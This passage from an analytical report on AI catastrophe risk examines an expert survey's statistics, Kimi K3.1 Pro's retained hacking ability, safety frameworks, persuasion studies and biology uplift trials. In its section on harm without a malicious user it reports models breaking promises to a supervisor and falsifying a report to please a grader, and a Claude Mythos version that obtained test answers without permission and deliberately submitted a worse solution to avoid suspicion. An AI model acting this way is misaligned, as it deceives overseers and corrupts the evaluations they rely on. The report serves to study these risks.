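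standard deviation ≈ (27.5 − 15.1) ÷ 3.92 × √84 ≈ 29 points

The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, is also about 29 points for power concentration and about 27 for dangerous capabilities. If some of those experts skipped the question, the true figures are a little lower. The standard deviation in the imaginary panel is also 29 points.

The weapons experts' answers had a mean of 21% and a standard deviation of 29 points. Since no answer can be below 0%, some must have been far above the mean. For example, if one expert in five said 79% and the rest said 6.5%, the mean and standard deviation would be the same. The real answers surely varied more smoothly, but most of the weapons experts probably gave less than 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. One panellist gave governance failure a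 40% chance of causing catastrophe, against a panel average of 14%. Another, rating discrimination by AI, gave a 70% chance of substantial harm, 30% of severe harm and 0% of catastrophe.

Each expert spread 100 points over all five levels, so a bar of 12% in the charts means that experts put an average of 12 points on catastrophe. MIT's *Delphi findings*, the page that presents the charts, incorrectly describes the bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic".

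The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The average of these estimates is 17% and the median is 13%. The group published 9.7%, which matches the geometric mean of the odds, a method that gives very low answers more weight than a plain average does. One of the six reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%.

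A government that cannot tell which experts are right has reason to use the plain mean, because it gives the alarmed minority some weight. The imaginary panel's median of 2% does not reflect the ten alarmed experts' estimates at all. But the mean doesn't describe what a typical expert thinks. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can calculate the medians and compare them with the means.

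### The chance of at least one catastrophe

If catastrophes in the five areas were independent, the panel's mitigated figures would imply this chance of at least one by 2030:

1 − (0.88³ × 0.89²) = 1 − 0.54 = 46%

If the catastrophes always came together, the chance of at least one would be about 12%. The risks are unlikely to be independent, because unexpectedly fast progress in AI would raise several of them at once. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn in a footnote against inferring that experts think at least one catastrophe is likely.

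Disagreement among the experts makes the 46% even less reliable. Suppose the same ten people on the imaginary panel are certain of a catastrophe in all five areas, while the other ninety give each area a 2% chance and consider the five independent. Each of the ninety then puts the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%, and the average across the whole panel is about 19%. A reader who had only the average for each area, 11.8%, and treated the areas as independent would get 47%.

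### Other forecasts and their definitions

Saeri and colleagues find their results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. They cite a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, and also mention the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Hadshar describes how 89 experts and 80 superforecasters debated catastrophic risks in that tournament over several months. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

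| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or more, or another top-level harm | 2025 to 2030 | 21%, or 12% with mitigation |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | AI catastrophe with 800 million deaths | By 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | AI malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 25% |
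| Metaculus, lower threshold | AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 75% |

The 25% comes from Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which 36 people had answered, and it only weakly supports the survey's probabilities. The question's death threshold is a thousandth of the survey's, which makes the event more likely, but its financial threshold is twice as high. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the question also excludes cases where a person orders the harm or negligently fails to monitor the system. That rules out nearly everything in the weapons and cyberattacks category, as well as job losses from automation that works as intended. Metaculus' companion question, which has lower thresholds, got an answer three times as high. Also, "within a factor of ten" of 12% covers any probability from 1.2% to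 100%.

The survey's probabilities are at least 34 times as high as the tournament's, but the tournament's definition of catastrophe required 800 times as many deaths and could not be met by financial losses alone. Saeri and colleagues cite this difference as their reason for not comparing the two directly. The tournament also ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

A better comparison would treat each harm separately and estimate how much AI adds to the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions like this, which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered. They estimated the chance that a catastrophe from any source would kill more than 10% of humanity, and separately the chance that AI would directly cause one. Other questions covered financial losses from cybercrime and whether any of the ten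 largest economies would become authoritarian. For many of the questions, forecasters had to assume a particular pace of AI progress. If two people disagree under the same assumption, they disagree about the risk and not just about the pace of progress, a distinction the survey of 24 risks can't show.

### Whether risk specialists overestimate

People who study AI risk presumably chose the subject because it worried them, which may raise their estimates. They also volunteered for the survey and rated only their own fields, which could push the figures up further. Saeri and colleagues accept this, and add that in earlier research subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They argue that experts were still the better choice because generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

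The superforecasters' lower probabilities aren't necessarily right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. This removes a reason to defer to superforecasters, but it can't show who is right about catastrophes, because if none happens by 2030, a forecaster who said 0.01% and one who said 0.35% will receive almost the same score.

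Superforecasters have recently done worse at predicting the pace of AI itself. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

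The experts' forecasts may also have been too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, a year after the paper. A single early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but it fits Todd's finding that experts, too, expected slower progress than occurred.

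Todd's results weaken the case for dismissing the panel as alarmist. A forecaster who expects AI to be weak in 2030 will expect little harm from it, and the forecast of weak AI now looks wrong. The panel answered in late 2025, so its members may also have assumed slower progress than has occurred. But mathematics scores and revenue measure only what AI can do and what people pay for it. An epidemic also requires someone who wants to start one, successful laboratory work, and a failed public health response. Experts could be right about the technology and still overestimate how often those other conditions are met.

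The survey's probabilities are hard to check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to test anyone's calibration, meaning whether events that someone calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. They advise using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than planning around a single number. For the panel's five areas, this means taking seriously that many informed people see a route to catastrophe, but not basing budgets on a specific estimate such as 12% or 11%.

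### What "pragmatic" covered

The written comments show that panellists imagined the pragmatic mitigations scenario very differently. For dangerous capabilities, one assumed controls on computing power, compulsory tests before release, and incident reporting. Another, writing about misalignment, expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. A panellist who rated power concentration assumed that the mitigations "target safety, not competition" and that antitrust law would move too slowly to matter. For cyberattacks, one took the scenario to mean that all sides acquire the same abilities and reach a rough balance.

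Saeri and colleagues reply that a detailed scenario would have made experts accept assumptions about future policy that they might reasonably reject. They accept that the short description added noise. It may also have biased comparisons between risk areas. If most of the weapons experts pictured strict compulsory testing while most of the power concentration experts left out antitrust enforcement, power concentration would look harder to mitigate simply because its experts had assumed weaker measures. The 11% for power concentration would then partly reflect what the experts considered politically realistic.

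One participant, after lowering an estimate by about five points, wondered how much of such a shift was just a habit of moving by a round number. Mean severity fell by roughly half a level for every risk, though the risks range from offensive content to engineered pathogens. Mitigation might help equally with all of them, but it seems at least as likely that many people, asked to rate the same risk with and without precautions, subtracted a standard amount.

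### The comparison with dams

Saeri and colleagues claim that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is intolerable, citing dam-safety guidelines from the US Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers. On the study's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative adds that such a finding would trigger mandatory mitigation. Under the Bureau's guidelines, there is reason to act once a dam's estimated chance of failure exceeds about 1 in 10,000 a year. A 12% chance over five years is about 1 in 40 a year, which is 250 times as high.

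Comparing the survey's percentages with a dam safety limit has two weaknesses. First, the limit is meant for engineering estimates, which are based on a dam's design, inspections and the record of floods and earthquakes. Saeri and colleagues write in a footnote that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that they use 10% only as a reference level, so it is inconsistent to compare those percentages with the limit. Second, dam standards exist mainly to protect lives, whereas the survey's catastrophes include a million engineers out of work for a year.

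Even so, the conclusion would hold if the survey's probabilities were far too high. If only a hundredth of the 12% for weapons and cyberattacks represents a real chance of a million deaths, and the rest reflects financial losses, confusion and excessive worry, the remaining risk is 0.12% over five years, or about 1 in 4,000 a year. That is still more than twice the Bureau's line for a single dam, and very few dams could kill a million people. The comparison is of little use for unemployment, because most of the harm there is lost income, and no dam-safety rule sets a tolerable level for that.

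## Dangerous capabilities: what Kimi K3.1 Pro could still do after its developer acted

The panel expected mitigation to cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, but nobody told the experts which measures to assume. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI measured the effect of one real precaution, which was removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company was about to release the model, which the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents as Moonshot AI's most capable open-weight model.

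The restricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on a hacking test, while a similar version without the precaution scored 90.5% (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot published the restricted version's weights on 4 November.

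### What the hacking test measures

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended, such as hand over a file of passwords. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Moonshot's test, xdev-bench-hard, requires a model to find vulnerabilities and exploit them in a controlled environment. The test leaves out much of a real attack, such as choosing a victim, avoiding the victim's security staff and doing damage once inside.

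The precaution doubled the share of problems that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the share it solved, which matters more to an attacker, fell by only about a tenth, from 90.5% to 81%. The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, instead of the 57.5 points it would have risen without the precaution, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase.

Moonshot wrote this test itself, but results on ExploitBench, an outside test of similar skills, point the same way. The Decoder reported a score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against 76.2% for American models. Moonshot's own figure for K3.1 Pro is 74.7%. The two Kimi scores may come from different set-ups, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain. Moonshot's launch figures, which appear in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, also include the newest competitors:

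| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | GLM-5.3 (Chinese competitor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 100 | 91.0 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 42.4 | 34.5 | 15.0 |
| xdev-bench-hard | 81.0 | no score | no score | 57.1 |

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and by these figures it met that aim. But the standard is relative, so whenever a leading company releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot may publish the weights of a more capable model too. GPT-6 Astra already has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the standard now permits any score on that benchmark.

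### Why so much ability survived

Moonshot had found hacking material in two stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One was mid-training, in which a developer trains a partly trained model on additional selected text. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company removed the material from both stages and kept general programming.

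The model's initial training may be part of the explanation. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it probably still had whatever K3 had learned about computer security from its initial training text.

The larger reason is probably that hacking is mostly programming. To find a vulnerability, a person or a model reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it goes wrong, runs it, and revises the guess if the code does something unexpected. Programmers do the same when they fix a bug. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro through much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task, and its general skills improved. One ranking uses real users' sessions to measure how reliably models issue commands through a shell, the text interface that programmers and intruders both use. K3 scored 4.5 points below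 the average model and K3.1 Pro scored 7.9 points above it, IT之家 reports.

Some evidence suggests that missing data can matter more than this. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits, and The Decoder offers a possible reason. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking. If the accusation is true, this gap may have held K3 back a good deal. It didn't hold K3.1 Pro back for long, though, so removing data may delay a skill more than prevent it.

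Moonshot could also have removed general programming tasks, but programming is much of what its customers pay for. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A company that gave up this performance to make its model worse at hacking would lose business to competitors that did not.

### What publication makes permanent

Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model. Companies need a separate agreement only if they sell access to it and take in more than $20 million a year. As with any open-weight model, Moonshot cannot recall downloaded copies or update their safeguards. Other people can also train the model further, so 81% is a lower bound on what the published model can do on this test.

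Safeguards offered little protection even before publication, at least in the previous model, Kimi K3. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, an American government testing centre, evaluated K3 together. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 was therefore limited mainly by its ability, and K3.1 Pro is more capable.

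The full model takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, which is far too much for a home computer. Its size keeps out casual users but not a state or a well-funded criminal group. Defenders can use the model too, and Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. As owners repair the flaws that K3.1 Pro can find, the model becomes less useful for attacking their systems, but systems that are never repaired remain just as exposed.

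Anthropic took a different approach with Mythos 5, which Fortune (2026) describes as reportedly the most capable model at hacking tasks. Fortune says that only a small number of companies may use it, under a programme for finding and fixing flaws in critical software. Anthropic built its public model, Fable 5, on Mythos 5 and uses classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to block advanced attacks. The ability to carry out these attacks is still in the model, but Anthropic decides who can use it and can change the classifiers or close an account at any time.

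That control depends on the security around the weights, and it becomes less useful once somebody publishes an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores of the leading closed ones. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The gap in hacking may be longer, because Raschka compared general ability and Moonshot had deliberately weakened its model's hacking ability. Even so, restricting a dangerous skill in a closed model may give the rest of the world only months to prepare, and probably not many years.

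### From a capability test to a statement of risk

The leading closed developers publish safety frameworks that set out in advance which test results call for which precautions. For example, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, crossed its threshold of giving significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make biological or chemical weapons. The company had ruled this out for earlier models but could not rule it out for Opus 4. It therefore added classifiers against dangerous requests about such weapons and more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the model's weights.

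In October 2025 Anthropic also published a pilot report on a separate danger, that its models might sabotage people's work of their own accord. It judged the risk of this contributing to a catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. Because Anthropic stated this residual risk in words, one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million, and neither can compare it with the panel's 12%.

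Thresholds also depend on tests that are hard enough. When a model scores 100% on ExploitBench, its developer can't tell from the score how much more the model can do.

A framework is more demanding if the developer also promises to stop when its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic had made such promises, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if competitors did not. It still tests and restricts its models. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that dropping the commitments was one of the complaints in a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

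Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. By Raschka's measure, the lead is about three months, which would not allow much of a pause. Qian objects that the same argument could be made if the lead were six or twelve months.

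### Harm without a malicious user

Most of the dangers described so far could be classed under weapons and cyberattacks, because they concern what a hostile person might do with a model. Saeri and colleagues list dangerous capabilities separately because they can also cause harm that nobody intended. A model might break into a computer system because that was the quickest way to finish an ordinary task.

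That would happen often only if a model pursued something other than what its developer wants. This could come about through reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it predicts a grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, nobody can tell such a model from a well-behaved one by watching it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in one training run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences were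 swapped.

Both copies then received the same coding job. Each first had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the job. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards completion | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
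| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader much more strongly than the early version did. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking its promise more often in the second column. In a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify a report to regulators, the gap was again small early in training and large later.

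The researchers tested whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, using conflicts over harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks. Each conflict was between two of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. During training, the grader gained influence relative to each of the other three. The balance among those three changed comparatively little, which would be odd if the model had just become better at learning from documents.

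Training that rewarded cheating made the tendency stronger. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. After this training, the grader's influence on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an older relative of K3.1 Pro.

Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 had received no safety training, so their percentages don't describe any product on sale. But they also collect evidence from other developers and testers that newer models may behave similarly. In one case documented by Anthropic, a version of Claude Mythos obtained a test's answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

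A model that behaves well because it expects someone to grade its honesty will pass a test of honesty, and under any framework that relies on tests, the developer will then report a low residual risk. But the result is weak evidence of what the model will do when nobody is grading it.

### Persuasion, measured against people

The survey's definition of dangerous capabilities also includes persuasion and manipulation. A system that could talk people into anything would not need to hack their computers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how close current models come to this ability in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

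In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. People who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points further towards the proposal than people who had chatted about something unrelated. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

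The AI's persuasive advantage over debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around it. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's views more, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

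The researchers also tested an AI against professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

A median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

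Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to a covert campaign in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

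The two studies make it look unlikely, for now, that chatbots could control what large numbers of people believe. The large effects required people to sit through an argument, and most of the change did not last. A shift of one or two points could still decide a close election, which is serious but far less severe than the global democratic collapse on the survey's scale. A system could cause a catastrophe more directly by persuading the few people responsible for checking it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, but they tested members of the public, and an auditor who expects manipulation may be harder to persuade.

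### Two views of the next few years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the remark in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

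Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a calmer view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They also see a widening gap between AI's excellent performance on tasks whose results a computer can check and its weaker performance on open-ended ones.

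The reward-seeking experiments support Christiano's premise about training but do not establish his conclusion, because breaking a promise about a file-editing tool is far less serious than seizing power. A takeover would involve long, open-ended work against people who resist. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, models are weakest at that kind of work, and institutions will be slow to give them the access they would need. How long these limits protect anyone depends on whether companies keep control of that access while they compete to hand more work to agents.

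### Which rules limit capability

Most official measures now in force or due to take effect require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

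The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies have agreed to its first deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Measure | Main requirements | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Disclosure |
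| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure and checking |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Company procedures and checking |
| Company frameworks | Tests, thresholds, safeguards, restricted access | Access to capabilities |
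| Moonshot's removal of data | None; the company chose it | Capability itself |

Disclosure can still change what companies do. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so voluntary promises become legally binding once the framework includes them. However, the developer writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and gives a reason within 30 days. The fines are also small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

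Auditors can catch a developer that exaggerates its safeguards or treats a good test result as proof of good behaviour, and they may lead a company to delay a release. But none of the three state laws, as described here, bars a company from releasing a model whose hacking or persuasive ability exceeds a set level. The federal government can hold back individual models in other ways, including through export controls.

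Moonshot is not among the six companies in the accord, and American states would struggle to enforce a fine against a company in Beijing. The Chinese government may do more. A week before the K3.1 Pro announcement, it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware and restrictions on tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities, The Indian Express reported. The draft was still open for comment in October. If the final rules treat publishing a model's weights as an export, they could limit what Moonshot releases next, but they could not remove the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

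## Biological weapons: a laboratory trial and forecasts of epidemics

Making a biological weapon requires delicate laboratory work by hand, so an attacker would need more than a model's knowledge of biology. Bioterrorism has also been very rare, so there are few past attacks to study. Researchers have therefore tested volunteers on harmless versions of the work and asked experts to forecast the risk of an epidemic. Two of the experiments, both published in February 2026, seem at first to contradict each other.

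### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run by Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. These novices worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

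Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that usually guard against dangerous requests.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a statement of each goal, but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

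Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded at each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
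| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the models helped novices finish the whole sequence.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

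A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, and with only nine successes in total, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, doubling the odds of success would raise the rate to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. So even if AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would have had an almost two-in-three chance of not detecting the effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

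Individual steps provide more data than completed tasks, because many more people got partway. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. These 21 results are not independent evidence, since anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three. When the researchers instead analysed how far each person got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

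The AI group's clearest gain was in growing cells, which it managed about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the others. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even a lower chance of success, but not a fourfold gain. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

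### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

By early 2025, models already outscored most virologists on written questions about failed experiments. One explanation for their small effect in the laboratory is that the work requires tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot easily learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation because videos show how to do the work.

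The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With others at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The notebooks show that only 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded.

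That changes the estimate of how hard the manual work was. The success rate rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29) when only people who started with a sound plan are counted. If all 60 people had started with one and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. This is probably too optimistic, because people who found a sound plan may also have been better at lab work. Still, 31 of the 60 had gone wrong before their manual skill could matter.

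If a lack of tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, better models would change little until they came with better ways to teach hands-on skills. Bad advice is a less lasting obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and that they handle badly worded questions much better than the older models did.

### No full repeat with newer models

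The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to a post by Luca Righetti, one of its authors, for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The three companies have since released much stronger models.

Users may also get better at working with the models. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined images of their cells or equipment. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so practice alone may not help much. An attacker could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks. But the trial was easier than an attack in some ways. It supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, simplified some of the work and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Active Site adds that the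 virus in its trial is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

Nobody seems to have published a full repeat with 2026 models. The closest substitute is a test in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026. Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of its model Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. It concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the test had few participants, one of whom was a significant outlier, and it involved no laboratory work. The company says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

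Laboratory evidence was even more limited before Active Site's trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier trials, one with eight participants and one with ten. The first found no evidence of uplift, and the second showed a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it.

Righetti puts the cost of this trial at $1.9 million, less than one might expect for one so large, and calls skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. Timing is a harder problem, because a company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months and tightening safeguards if the result is bad. This works for closed models but, as Righetti accepts, not for releases that a developer cannot roll back, such as open-weight models.

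### Four times the accuracy on a computer

The other experiment was done entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87.

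Novices with AI outscored experts working without it on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On one of these, which asks why a virology experiment has gone wrong, leading experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models working alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. The novices therefore failed to use much of the models' ability.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so these figures do not mean that a novice with a chatbot understands viruses better than a virologist. The sample was also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people typically did one programming task each. A few participants found some of the test questions online.

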